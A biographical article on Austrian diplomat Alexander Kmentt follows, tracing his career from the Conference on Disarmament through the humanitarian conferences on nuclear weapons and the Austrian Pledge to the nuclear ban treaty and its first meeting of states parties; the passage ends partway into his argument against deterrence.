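# Alexander Kmentt: an Austrian diplomat's career from the nuclear ban treaty to autonomous weapons

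## Who is Alexander Kmentt, and how did he become a disarmament specialist?

Alexander Kmentt (born 1965) is an Austrian career diplomat who has spent most of his working life on disarmament and is known for his work on nuclear and autonomous weapons. In the 2010s he helped build the case for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), based on what nuclear explosions do to people. The 2017 treaty bans nuclear weapons for the states that join it, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. In the 2020s he led Austria's effort to get international rules on autonomous weapons systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated them.

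Kmentt has been Austria's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva since 1 December 2025, according to UN Geneva's *Mission permanente de l'Autriche auprès de l'Office des Nations Unies*. The earlier dates in this table come from the official CV in *New Permanent Representative of Austria Presents Credentials to the Director-General*, from the UN Information Service in Geneva.

| Years | Post |
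|---|---|
| 1994–1997 | Various posts in the Austrian foreign ministry, including six months at the embassy in Prague |
| 1997–2000 | Cultural attaché, Austrian Cultural Institute, New York |
| 2000–2004 | Deputy permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament, Geneva |
| 2005–2006 | Deputy director of the ministry's disarmament department and head of its nuclear unit |
| 2006 | Chair of the EU's working group on non-proliferation |
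| 2006–2011 | Special assistant to the head of the nuclear test-ban organisation (CTBTO), Vienna |
| 2011–2016 | Director for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation |
| 2016–2019 | Ambassador to the EU's Political and Security Committee, Brussels |
| 2019–2020 or 2021 | Senior visiting research fellow, King's College London |
| 2021–2025 | Director for disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation, second term |
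| Since December 2025 | Permanent representative to the United Nations, Geneva |

Sources differ on when Kmentt's fellowship at King's College ended. His official CV and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, both give 2020. The European Leadership Network, a group of security-policy specialists to which he belongs, dates the fellowship from 2019 to 2021 in its profile *Alexander Kmentt*.

Nagasaki named him a "Peace Correspondent" in 2019. In 2021 he received the Simons Foundation's award for leadership in peace and disarmament and the International Peace Bureau's MacBride Peace Prize, and in 2025 he received the Austrian Red Cross's Humanitarian Award. The Nuclear-Free Future Award's *Alexander Kmentt, Austria* also lists a 2015 prize that his official CV omits.

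### Before disarmament

Kmentt took a law degree at Graz and a master's in international relations at Cambridge, then joined the foreign ministry in 1994. The official account of his first six years there mentions no work on weapons, but his interest in disarmament may predate the job. Jennifer Allen Simons, who presented the 2021 award, recalled in The Simons Foundation's *Ambassador Alexander Kmentt* that as a young man he joined protests against the deployment of nuclear missiles in Europe in the 1980s and against French nuclear testing in the 1990s. She called him an activist but added that he rejects the word.

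That is second-hand, from a speech praising him that gets at least one other part of his career wrong. It also doesn't explain how he came to specialise in disarmament. His ministry, which decides where its diplomats serve, sent him to Geneva in 2000.

### A negotiating body that did not negotiate

The Conference on Disarmament dates from 1979. Global Issues' *Deadlock over disarmament 'not acceptable'* (2024) calls it the world's only multilateral forum for disarmament negotiations, though "only standing forum" would be more exact, since states have made several disarmament treaties elsewhere. Its 65 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They must also reach consensus on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything, which means a single government that objects to one item can hold up all the others.

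The Conference's last product was the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Brauch (2003), in *Kein Arbeitsprogramm* ("No work programme"), dated the standstill from 1997 and found that it was continuing at the end of 2002. In August 2003 China softened its demand for negotiations on an arms race in outer space, which raised hopes of a deal, but the session closed in September without one. That was the fifth year in a row without a work programme, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *The Conference on Disarmament Concludes Another Frustrating Year* (2003), and Kmentt was in Geneva for most of those five years.

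After returning as ambassador, Kmentt described the period in his *Statement to the Conference on Disarmament* (2026). He remembered that the Conference had stalled, but its delegates still took it seriously, and people called it "the most exclusive club in town". Many of the delegates had negotiated the test-ban treaty. Senior diplomats were working hard to end the deadlock, including through the "Amorim Proposal" for a programme of work, named after the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim.

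Kmentt is much harsher about the present Conference, which he called "an excluding and undemocratic forum". He blamed outdated procedures, "veto mindsets" and a lack of political will. He argued that limiting membership makes sense for a body that negotiates, but not for one whose members only hold discussions and block other states' requests even to observe. The argument is hard to fault on its own terms. But this was his view in 2026, after another two decades of stalemate, and we can't infer from it what he concluded as a younger diplomat in 2004.

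Other governments see less of a problem with the consensus rule. During a 2013 debate covered in Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts*, the United States wanted to keep the rule for everything beyond small procedural matters, and Pakistan said it didn't understand why the situation caused "so much discomfort". Both have nuclear weapons, and under the rule the Conference can't adopt a treaty limiting those weapons without their agreement. Austria doesn't reject consensus outright. Eberl (2025), in *Statement by the Republic of Austria*, told a UN disarmament debate in New York that the principle leads to solutions "when applied in good faith". She also said that the Conference had failed to produce any substantive work since the test-ban treaty nearly thirty years earlier.

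### Landmines, and a treaty without the holdouts

Kmentt's Geneva post also covered anti-personnel mines. The states that wanted to ban them had negotiated a treaty among themselves, outside the Conference, without waiting for the United States. They finished negotiating the treaty, known as the Ottawa Convention, in Oslo in September 1997, and it came into force in March 1999.

Kmentt arrived in Geneva three years after the talks on this treaty ended, so the Simons Foundation speech is wrong that he helped negotiate it from there. Thomas Hajnoczi led Austria's delegations, according to the European Leadership Network's *Thomas Hajnoczi*. Kmentt's documented work on the treaty came later, when its members were putting it into practice. He attended their 2002 meeting as a counsellor at Austria's Geneva mission, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's list of participants. In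 2003 and 2004 he was press contact for Wolfgang Petritsch, the Austrian ambassador whom the members had chosen to preside over their first review conference, in Nairobi.

One of the press releases that carried Kmentt's telephone number, the Nairobi Summit on Mine-Free World's *US Landmines Policy* (2004), dealt with the main objection to a treaty of this kind, that a ban is worth little if a leading military power ignores it. Washington had just announced that it would stay outside the convention and give up only "persistent" mines, and those only after 2010. Petritsch replied that the convention's 141 members had destroyed more than 31 million stockpiled mines, and that the use and supply of the weapon had fallen markedly. He rejected the idea that the convention was "a rogue effort" by states of no military weight.

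The ban draws on international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight but does not forbid war itself. Among other things, it requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. A mine explodes under whoever steps on it, sometimes years after the fighting has stopped.

Kmentt later described how campaigning governments turned this into a case for prohibition. In Kmentt (2024), *Disarmament, arms control and non-proliferation as an example*, a German-language article for the Austrian Journal of Political Science, he recalls that supporters of the ban did not dispute that mines were militarily useful, but weighed this against the long-term suffering of civilians. He thinks the military arguments can hardly be sustained in that comparison. The supporters also preferred a strong, clear prohibition to a weaker rule that more states would accept. As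 a result, some of the states with the largest stocks may never join. Kmentt regards landmines as the starting point of Austria's leading role in this field, and says that Austria and like-minded states then applied the same approach, now known as humanitarian disarmament, to cluster munitions and later to nuclear weapons.

Kmentt's portfolio also included the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on particular weapons. He is listed as a deputy head of Austria's delegation to the 2004 CCW meeting (United Nations, 2004). The treaty's members also decide by consensus, and about ten years later the CCW became the forum where states discussed autonomous weapons.

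### The nuclear unit and the NPT

From 2005, Kmentt was back in Vienna as deputy director of the disarmament department and head of its nuclear unit. For a country without nuclear weapons, that work centres on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty allows five states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to hold nuclear weapons, but Article 6 obliges them to pursue disarmament. All other members renounce the weapons but keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Members review the treaty about every five years.

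Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that the states without weapons are keeping their promise, but the treaty sets no deadline for the five nuclear-weapon states to disarm and provides no inspectors to check whether they do. In an interview with Giacomo (2022), *The Humanitarian Case for Banning Nuclear Weapons*, Kmentt remarked drily that some states' record on Article 6 "leaves some scope for improvement, to say the least". He also described the NPT as a framework treaty that needs further instruments to make it work, and gave the Agency's inspection system as an example of such an instrument for non-proliferation.

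In 2006, when Austria held the EU's rotating presidency, Kmentt chaired the working group in which member governments coordinate their positions on non-proliferation. The EU then included two nuclear-armed states (Britain and France), many NATO members that relied on American nuclear weapons for protection, and a few neutral countries like Austria. So chairing the group meant dealing with most of the Western disagreements about nuclear weapons.

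### The test-ban organisation

Later in 2006 Kmentt took a five-year sabbatical from the ministry to work for the CTBTO, the Vienna organisation preparing for the nuclear test-ban treaty to take effect. The treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, but it is not yet in force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

The organisation operates anyway. Its stations pick up seismic waves, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive traces, so a test would be hard to hide. The network has around 500 monitoring and communication facilities, an investment of a billion dollars, and the backing of some 180 member states, according to the World Academy of Art and Science's profile *Tóth, Tibor*. Tóth, the Hungarian diplomat whom Kmentt assisted, headed the organisation from 2005 to 2013.

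Tóth's public statements show some of what the office was dealing with. In May 2009 Tòth (2009), in *Statement by Ambassador Tibor Tòth*, told a preparatory meeting for the next NPT review that his organisation had not addressed such a forum "in a sustained way" since the 2000 cycle. Ten days after that meeting ended, North Korea announced a nuclear test. It had never signed the test-ban treaty, which was not yet in force, but Tóth (2009), in *Statement by Tibor Tóth*, condemned the test as "a serious violation of the norm" that the treaty had established. In effect, he was claiming that a widely supported prohibition carries weight even against a state that has not accepted it. The norm did not stop North Korea, which tested four more times by 2017.

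Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, later made a similar claim for it. There is little evidence connecting Tóth's office to that argument. Kmentt has talked about his first years in Geneva but does not appear to have publicly described the years from 2005 to 2011.

### Why neutral Austria invests in disarmament

In 2011 he returned to the ministry as director of the whole disarmament department. Austria has been neutral since 1955 and belongs to no military alliance. Kmentt's 2024 article, which he labels a personal opinion, is largely about why such a country should spend diplomatic effort on other states' weapons.

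Kmentt attributes Austria's support for disarmament to self-interest. As a small state between two Cold War blocs, Austria could not protect itself by force, so it looked to international law and organisations, and Kmentt thinks this reasoning still holds. He wants law to restrain the strongest states. Austria's delegation made a similar argument at a July 2026 meeting on the treaty against cluster munitions, describing small and medium-sized countries as "particularly dependent on the rule of law" (*Second Preparatory Meeting for the Third Review Conference*, 2026). Kmentt distinguishes this position from pacifism. He writes that disarmament policy should not be confused with "Waffen nieder" ("lay down your arms"), the slogan that the Austrian novelist Bertha von Suttner made famous.

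Kmentt admits that Austrians are often accused of free-riding, since they can hold to their principles while their NATO neighbours defend them. He says that only a credible contribution will answer the charge. He supports strengthening the army, but complains that the defence budget rose sharply after Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine while the foreign ministry could expect nothing comparable. He was running a foreign-ministry department when he wrote that, so readers may want to discount the complaint a little.

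His case also depends on his judgement that Russia probably doesn't pose the kind of direct military threat to NATO states or Austria that it poses to Ukraine. He worries more about cyberattacks, disinformation, energy blackmail and nuclear rhetoric. He concedes that the situation would get worse if the United States weakened its commitment to NATO's mutual defence.

The part of the article most relevant to his own career is about diplomats' room for manoeuvre. NATO allies have to coordinate their positions with one another, and above all with Washington. Austria doesn't, so its diplomats can push for new law that an ally's diplomats could not propose. The difference was modest for landmines, since most NATO governments joined the ban anyway, but larger for nuclear weapons, because the allies rely on American ones for their protection.

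## How did he help build the case for banning nuclear weapons?

In May 2010, the year before Kmentt took over the disarmament department, all members at the NPT review conference, including the five nuclear-weapon states, expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". Kmentt's later work on nuclear weapons would rest on these words. Potter (2017), in *Disarmament Diplomacy and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, calls them a "little-noticed phrase" and sees them as the foundation of the later ban treaty. Kmentt was on sabbatical at the test-ban organisation at the time, and there is no sign that he helped draft them.

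Between 2012 and 2015 most of the world's governments used that phrase to turn the nuclear debate towards what the weapons do to people and how easily they might go off. They did so through joint statements and three conferences, known together as the Humanitarian Initiative. Kmentt organised the last and largest conference, in Vienna. He then wrote an insider's account for *The human cost of nuclear weapons*, an issue of the International Committee of the Red Cross's journal dated 2015 but published in 2016. His account is the best source for much of the diplomacy, but he was a party to the dispute and twice calls the nuclear powers' boycott of the early conferences "ill-advised".

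### How one sentence became a mandate

In April 2010 the ICRC's president, Jakob Kellenberger, told diplomats in Geneva that the organisation found it hard to see how any use of nuclear weapons could comply with international humanitarian law. He meant the speech to influence the NPT review conference a few weeks later. The conference's final document included the first explicit reference to humanitarian consequences in an agreed NPT document since the treaty's 1968 preamble.

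The sentence itself only expressed a concern, but the first item of the same document's action plan committed every member to policies compatible with the NPT and with the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. States without nuclear weapons read the two passages together. Only the nuclear-weapon states could dismantle warheads or change their doctrines, but any government could draw attention to the consequences and say it was carrying out the NPT. According to Kmentt's ICRC article, the combination "became seen as a de facto mandate".

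The nuclear-weapon states did not read the sentence as a mandate. Kmentt suspects that they had accepted it as a routine drafting concession in an unusually hopeful year. In a 2009 speech in Prague, Barack Obama had set out his vision of a world without nuclear weapons, and the United States and Russia had just concluded a new arms-reduction treaty. Apparently the nuclear-weapon states did not expect anyone to act on the sentence. Reading it as a mandate is defensible, though it infers a lot from a statement of concern.

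### From 16 states to 159

At a preparatory NPT meeting in Vienna in spring 2012, Switzerland read out a joint statement on behalf of 16 countries, including Austria, and Norway announced that it would host a conference on the subject. The group then took new versions of the statement to later NPT meetings and to the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament, and collected signatures for them.

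| Meeting | Read out by | States |
|---|---|---|
| NPT preparatory meeting, May 2012 | Switzerland | 16 |
| First Committee, October 2012 | Switzerland | 34 |
| NPT preparatory meeting, April 2013 | South Africa | 80 |
| First Committee, October 2013 | New Zealand | 125 |
| First Committee, October 2014 | New Zealand | 155 |
| NPT review conference, April 2015 | Austria | 159 |

The text hardly changed, apart from small adjustments to suit umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for protection. The signatories declared that it was in the interest of humanity's survival that nuclear weapons never be used again, "under any circumstances". Japan, an American ally, objected that this phrase went too far legally. South Africa, then coordinating the group, replied that the phrase was not a legal claim, since non-use would be in humanity's interest whatever one thought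 of the law. After an intense debate at home, Japan signed the text in October 2013 with the phrase still included.

Within days Australia proposed a second statement for American allies who found the first too strong. It had the support of 17 states in 2013, 20 in 2014 and 24 in 2015, and Japan and Finland eventually supported both statements. According to the Australian text, a ban alone would not guarantee the elimination of nuclear weapons unless the states that had them took part. Kmentt points out that the original statement did not mention a ban without those states. The allies objected because they expected, correctly, that the initiative would lead to such a ban.

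Still, not all 159 signatures meant support for prohibition. Kmentt (2020) later made this distinction in his lecture slides, *The Humanitarian Initiative and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, where he described the humanitarian approach as broader than the treaty that builds on it.

### Oslo and Nayarit

Norway held the first conference in Oslo in March 2013, with 127 states, UN agencies, the Red Cross and campaigners. (*The Humanitarian Impacts of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, a 2015 paper by Williams, Lewis and Aghlani for the London think tank Chatham House, gives 128 states.) The Norwegians kept politics out of the narrow programme, in which experts described what happens when a nuclear weapon explodes and who could help the victims. The Norwegian foreign minister concluded that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency, and that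 it might be impossible to build the capacity to do so.

Aid workers at a series of Chatham House workshops came to much the same view. But Williams and colleagues report that some participants disliked the question because they feared that planning a response could make nuclear use look more acceptable by suggesting that help would be available afterwards.

Mexico held the second conference in Nayarit in February 2014, and 146 states attended. The conference gave a whole session to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and added the subject of risk. Chatham House researchers presented cases in which states had come close to using nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair, a former American launch officer, explained the dangers in targeting, alert levels and launch procedures. The journalist Eric Schlosser, who had written a book about a near-catastrophe at a missile silo in Arkansas, spoke by video.

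The risk that a nuclear weapon might go off through an accident or a misjudgement made the humanitarian argument harder to dismiss. Governments that practise nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation, can answer any description of the consequences by saying that they keep the weapons so that nobody will use them, but this risk weakens that answer. *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons*, an account by the Vienna think tank VCDNP of a later talk about Kmentt's book, records his view that the near-misses and the effects on climate and farming won over states that had not previously been active on nuclear questions.

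### How the boycott helped

The five nuclear-weapon states stayed away from both conferences. Before Oslo they jointly told Norway that the meeting would "divert discussion away from the practical steps" needed for further reductions. India and Pakistan, which have nuclear weapons but are outside the NPT, did attend. Kmentt reports second-hand that France and Russia strongly opposed attending, while the United States and Britain were more willing, and that Washington stayed away to keep the five united.

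In his ICRC article he argues that the five assumed a nuclear debate without them would look futile and fade away. Many other governments, used to the deadlocked Conference on Disarmament, instead saw a chance to have the discussion that such bodies usually stifled. The absence of the United States, Britain and France from a fellow NATO member's conference also astonished some delegates.

The boycott also weakened the allies' case. During the Nayarit conference, Australia's foreign minister, Julie Bishop, published an article urging governments to engage nuclear countries rather than enrage them. This irritated many participants, because Mexico had invited those countries and they had declined.

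Attendance figures only partly support Kmentt's argument. The number of states attending rose from 127 to 146 during the boycott, but it rose again to 158 after the United States and Britain dropped the boycott. The boycott clearly failed to stop the initiative, but how much it helped is harder to measure.

Mexico closed the Nayarit conference with a summary issued under its own responsibility. In it, Mexico argued that states had eliminated other weapons after outlawing them, and that the time had come for a diplomatic process leading to "a legally binding instrument". Campaigners were delighted, but the umbrella states complained that Mexico had not adequately reflected their positions.

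### Vienna, December 2014

Austria had announced at the start of the Nayarit meeting that it would host the next conference, so it had to deal with this quarrel. Umbrella states repeatedly sent diplomats to the ministry in Vienna to ask whether Austria was planning a political outcome, and made clear that they would not support one. Meanwhile, the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), a coalition of campaign groups, insisted on significant progress towards negotiating a ban. Many supportive governments also thought that there had been enough fact-finding, though most did not say what should come next.

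Austria assured the umbrella states that the conference would not launch a diplomatic process and that the chair would try to reflect all views in the summary. Austria also tied the meeting closely to the NPT by presenting the meeting as a way to gather material for the treaty's 2015 review conference. An umbrella state that stayed away would have been shunning preparations to review a treaty it said it supported.

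At the same time, Austrian diplomats lobbied Washington. Kmentt lists several reasons why the timing was good. The boycott was antagonising more and more states and was hard to reconcile with Obama's Prague speech. Relations with Russia had deteriorated over Ukraine, so the five had less reason for solidarity. The State Department was also promoting the test-ban treaty at home by talking about the health effects of past nuclear tests, which gave American officials a subject they could discuss in Vienna.

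In November the United States announced that it would attend, and Britain followed. China sent a former diplomat, who registered as an academic. France and Russia stayed away. By Kmentt's own account, the Americans had reasons to come that had little to do with Austria, so his department probably helped by making attendance easy rather than by changing minds in Washington.

Almost 900 people took part. Victims of nuclear testing from Australia, the Marshall Islands and Utah gave evidence. Other speakers covered the effects on climate, food supplies and health, and one presented a simulation of a 200-kiloton explosion at Aviano, an Italian air base where the United States stores nuclear weapons. In the simulation, fallout spread over large parts of Europe within a few days.

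The Vienna conference also covered law and ethics, which the earlier conferences had left out. The organisers asked how existing rules on the environment, health and armed conflict applied to the consequences of a nuclear explosion, rather than reopening the old dispute over whether nuclear weapons are legal. The chair concluded that no comprehensive rule prohibited everyone from possessing, transferring, producing and using the weapons.

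Nobuo Hayashi of the University of Oslo compared nuclear weapons to torture, which people can judge wrong without first adding up its consequences. Pope Francis sent a message, and the Vatican declared in a paper that nuclear deterrence no longer stood "firmly on moral ground". Williams and colleagues describe this as a reversal, since the Vatican had tacitly accepted deterrence before.

### The Austrian Pledge

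The second assurance meant that the chair's summary could not recommend a way forward, because Austria recorded in it both the calls for a ban and the umbrella states' preference for gradual, "step-by-step" disarmament. Austria therefore issued a separate document in its own name, the Austrian Pledge. Michael Linhart, the foreign ministry's secretary-general, presented it. Few people had expected Austria to go beyond a summary, according to The Ecologist's *Austria's campaign to 'stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate' nuclear weapons*.

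The pledge's best-known phrase is "fill the legal gap". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but not nuclear ones. Austria called on all NPT members to find "effective measures" to fill this gap, so as to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons, and promised to work with others to do so. The words "effective measures" come from Article 6 of the NPT, so Austria could present a new legal instrument as a way of carrying out the NPT rather than as a rival to it.

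Austria also promised to work with governments, the Red Cross, parliamentarians and campaigners in efforts to "stigmatise, prohibit and eliminate" nuclear weapons. Putting prohibition before elimination matches the thinking behind the landmine ban.

The pledge did not specify a treaty, a forum or a date, or settle whether to proceed without the nuclear-armed states. Baum (2015), a commentator in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that the gap "presumably refers to a new ban treaty". The pledge's vagueness let cautious governments endorse it without committing to any particular process, while campaigners could treat it as a signal to start. One campaigner, writing for the European Leadership Network, counted at least 42 states that had said they were ready to join a process towards a ban.

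Austria formally kept its first assurance, since the conference launched nothing and the pledge bound only Austria. But Austria issued the pledge at the close of the same conference and spent the following months asking other states to sign up. An umbrella state that had come to Vienna because of the assurance had some reason to feel outmanoeuvred.

Baum supported the pledge but found faults in it. Austria had repeated the claim that humanity's survival depends on nuclear weapons never being used again. Baum objected that only large-scale use threatens survival, and that a small attack would be terrible but humanity would survive it. He also saw risks in the interim steps Austria proposed. For example, taking weapons off high alert makes an accidental launch less likely, but governments might rush to put them back on alert in a crisis, which could itself be dangerous.

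### The 2015 NPT conference

More than 70 states had endorsed the pledge by the time the NPT review conference opened in New York on 27 April 2015. Austria's foreign minister, Sebastian Kurz, read out the statement of the 159 states. Austria and 14 other members also proposed that the conference adopt recommendations based on the findings from Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna.

The nuclear-weapon states rejected this, saying that they had developed their deterrence doctrines in full knowledge of the consequences and that the three conferences had produced no relevant new information. Much of the evidence was indeed old. As Williams and colleagues note, humanitarian objections are as old as the weapons, and scientists published research on "nuclear winter" in 1983. Some of the material was newer, including a study by International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which found that earlier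 work had seriously underestimated how far even a limited nuclear war would reduce food production. Overall, though, the conferences mainly brought existing knowledge to diplomats' attention.

Agreement about the consequences also does not oblige a government to disarm. *The Next Great Hope* (2018), an academic critique from the realist school of international relations, develops this objection. It treats nuclear weapons as a problem of power and predicts that an approach built mainly on morality and law will fail, as earlier disarmament efforts did.

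The nuclear-weapon states and some of their allies also complained that the initiative distracted from the NPT or even undermined it. The organisers replied that it came out of the NPT's 2010 document and was a way of implementing it. They found the accusation especially unfair from governments that had made very little progress on their own part of the 2010 action plan. Kmentt adds that all five nuclear-weapon states were planning or discussing long-term modernisation of their arsenals. Williams and colleagues also judged the initiative compatible with the NPT, although Norway's foreign ministry had funded their research.

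This reply answers well whether the initiative was consistent with the treaty, but it is less clear whether the initiative made agreement harder in 2015. The disarmament talks moved to a small group at Algeria's mission in New York and made no progress. Kmentt writes that the humanitarian findings were perhaps the most contentious issue there. The conference president then put forward her own text on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, and the United States, Britain and Canada rejected it because of a dispute about the Middle East. The humanitarian dispute therefore contributed to the deadlock but was not the formal reason the conference failed.

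During the four weeks of the deadlocked conference, endorsements of the pledge rose from about 70 to 109. As it was no longer just one country's pledge, it became known as the Humanitarian Pledge. According to Kmentt, more states signed as it became clear that the nuclear-weapon states would not accept strong commitments. He later wrote in *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* that a prohibition was the one concrete step that states without nuclear weapons could take themselves.

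By mid-2015, 120 states had endorsed the pledge. Later accounts give 135 or 138, with 138 appearing in the Hiroshima Peace Culture Foundation's *English Newsletter 'PEACE CULTURE' No.91, August 2024* (2024). The reason for the difference is not documented. The UN General Assembly also voted to adopt the pledge, according to a University of Birmingham podcast transcript (2016), so some counts may include states that voted for it without formally endorsing it.

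### Kmentt's share of the credit

The Arms Control Association, an American organisation, named Kmentt its Arms Control Person of the Year for 2014, for organising the Vienna conference and for Austria's pledge. He won an online poll that closed on 7 January 2015. The association's announcement, *2014 Arms Control Person of the Year Announced* (2014), is misdated 8 January 2014, which may explain why some biographies date the award a year early. The two officials who had overseen the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons came second, and Pope Francis came third. The poll is better evidence of Kmentt's standing among people who follow arms control than of his influence on governments.

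Others had started the initiative. The Red Cross supplied the legal argument in 2010, and in 2011 its worldwide movement adopted a resolution in favour of eliminating nuclear weapons. Switzerland presented the first joint statement, and South Africa and New Zealand coordinated later ones. Norway created the conference format and risked annoying its allies. Mexico introduced the question of risk and was the first host to call for a binding instrument.

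ICAN gathered hundreds of activists around the conferences and pressed for a ban while many governments were undecided. The Acronym Institute's *Austrian Review of European and International Law*, a note on the British group's website, claims that the institute's lobbying with ICAN made the 2010 NPT language possible. The institute is describing its own influence, however, and Kmentt's account stresses Kellenberger's speech instead.

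Williams and colleagues, writing soon after the Vienna conference, do not mention Kmentt by name. In *The humanitarian turn in nuclear disarmament*, Gibbons lists "a small group of committed diplomats" among six factors behind the eventual treaty. Potter compares the treaty's history to the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event, and says that scholars still know too little about how governments and campaigners worked together.

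Kmentt's own article describes what "the Austrian hosts" did, so it doesn't show how much he personally decided. The assurances to the umbrella states, the approach to Washington and the search for endorsements all fell within the work of the department he ran, but Kurz and Linhart were his superiors, and their part in the decisions is unclear.

Austria's position in the group is easier to trace. In 2012 it was one of 16 states that signed a Swiss text, and Norway issued the invitation to a conference. By spring 2015 Norway and Denmark, both NATO members, had declined to co-sponsor the group's recommendations to the NPT conference, and Austria was speaking for 159 states.

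## What did he do for the nuclear ban treaty, and how does he answer its critics?

Austria promised in its 2014 pledge to help "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and 122 states voted in July 2017 for a treaty banning them. Kmentt had a smaller part in the treaty negotiations than in the conferences before them, because he left the disarmament department for Brussels in 2016. Thomas Hajnoczi led Austria's delegation at the negotiations, according to the European Leadership Network, as he had in the landmine talks twenty years earlier.

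### From the pledge to the treaty

Supporters of a ban took the idea to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide and no state has a veto. In 2015 the Assembly set up a working group on legal measures for nuclear disarmament. Norway, Mexico and Austria had pushed for a similar, earlier group in 2013, according to VCDNP. The nuclear-weapon states boycotted the new group, which recommended in August 2016 that negotiations on a ban begin in 2017. The Assembly's First Committee approved this in October by 123 votes to 38, with 16 abstentions, and the full Assembly confirmed it in December.

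Kmentt's official CV gives only the year of his move, so it is unclear how much of Austria's 2016 diplomacy he directed. Until 2019 he represented Austria on the EU's Political and Security Committee, where member states' ambassadors prepare the EU's common foreign and security policy.

Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica chaired the negotiations, which took place in New York in March 2017 and again in June and July. No nuclear-armed state took part. The anti-nuclear campaigner Gunter (2023) recounts in *Deterrence cannot afford to fail and is no basis for lasting peace* that on the first day Nikki Haley, the American ambassador to the UN, held a press conference outside the room to criticise the talks. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, cast the only vote against the final text, and Singapore abstained.

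States that join the treaty may not develop, test, produce, possess, transfer, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or help anyone else do so. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons, so Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Turkey would have to end their nuclear-sharing arrangements with the United States if they joined.

Kmentt explained to Giacomo that a nuclear-armed state can join the treaty in two ways. It can dismantle its weapons, have this verified and then join, much as South Africa gave up its arsenal before joining the NPT. Or it can join first and then destroy its weapons under an agreed plan with outside verification. The negotiators deliberately left the details open because the nuclear-armed states were absent.

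The delegations also argued about withdrawal. Most disliked a clause that would let a state leave if it decided its supreme interests were in danger, because they thought no security interest could justify mass destruction. The clause stayed as a compromise, but a state must give twelve months' notice and cannot leave during an armed conflict.

Members must also help victims of nuclear use and testing on their territory and clean up contaminated land, with support from other members. The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, 90 days after the fiftieth ratification.

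### The book

While a visiting fellow at King's College London, Kmentt wrote a book about these events, *The Treaty Prohibiting Nuclear Weapons: How It Was Achieved and Why It Matters* (Routledge, 2021). He said at the launch that he wanted to tell the story from a diplomat's perspective, because existing accounts had paid too little attention to governments.

The first two of the book's four parts give an insider's account of the Humanitarian Initiative and how its supporters dealt with opposition. The other two examine the arguments for and against the treaty, its effect on the nuclear debate so far, and how it might affect the non-proliferation system in the long run. Kmentt was posted to Brussels during the negotiations, so he presumably relied more on colleagues for that part.

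Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, praised the book's "meticulous sourcing" (VCDNP's paraphrase) and called it a primer on diplomacy. But she was a guest speaker at the launch, so her praise counts for less than an independent review would.

### Presiding over the first meeting

The treaty's members were supposed to hold their first meeting within a year of its entry into force. The pandemic delayed the meeting until 21–23 June 2022, when they gathered in Vienna and elected Kmentt as its president. Russia had begun its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months earlier, and Vladimir Putin had made nuclear threats. Forty-nine members attended, and 34 other states came as observers, including Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, according to the United Nations' *Report of the first Meeting of States Parties* (2022).

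Kmentt wanted to establish the treaty as serious work by governments. Before the meeting he told Giacomo that it was "not an activist gathering". He had asked a facilitator for each subject to prepare a paper proposing decisions, and he hoped members would broadly support these papers before arriving.

The time limits in this table come from *first Meeting of States Parties*, an article from the peace-news network CPNN, and the other decisions come from the UN report.

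| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| How long may a nuclear-armed state that joins take to destroy its weapons? | Ten years at most, with a possible extension of up to five |
| How soon must a member remove another country's weapons from its territory? | Within 90 days |
| Who will oversee and verify the destruction? | Left open for discussion between meetings |
| How will members help victims of nuclear use and testing? | Affected states will assess needs and draw up national plans; members will study whether to create a trust fund |
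| Who will give technical advice? | A new Scientific Advisory Group |

The time limits have had no practical effect so far because no nuclear-armed or host state has joined. The members also adopted "an ambitious 50-point action plan" (Hernández and Kimball, 2022, *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty*), which commits them to recruiting more states and promoting the arguments behind the treaty.

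In their declaration the members condemned "any and all nuclear threats, whether they be explicit or implicit". Kmentt later called this the clearest statement on the subject that states had ever agreed to. The members did not name Russia, which was consistent with their view that all nuclear threats are unacceptable, but a government that felt threatened by Moscow could reasonably have wanted more. Kmentt was blunter a year later. Speaking in a personal capacity, he accused Russia of using "nuclear blackmail" to cover an unlawful war and said that it must not succeed.

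### His argument against deterrence

That speech, the *Keynote Address by Ambassador Alexander Kmentt* (2023), is the fullest statement of his case against deterrence. He begins by explaining that deterrence requires a state to be able to inflict unacceptable damage and its opponents to believe that it is willing to do so. In theory, the more credible the threat, the less likely anyone is to use the weapons. Kmentt quotes a description of this as a scheme for "making war less probable by making it more probable".

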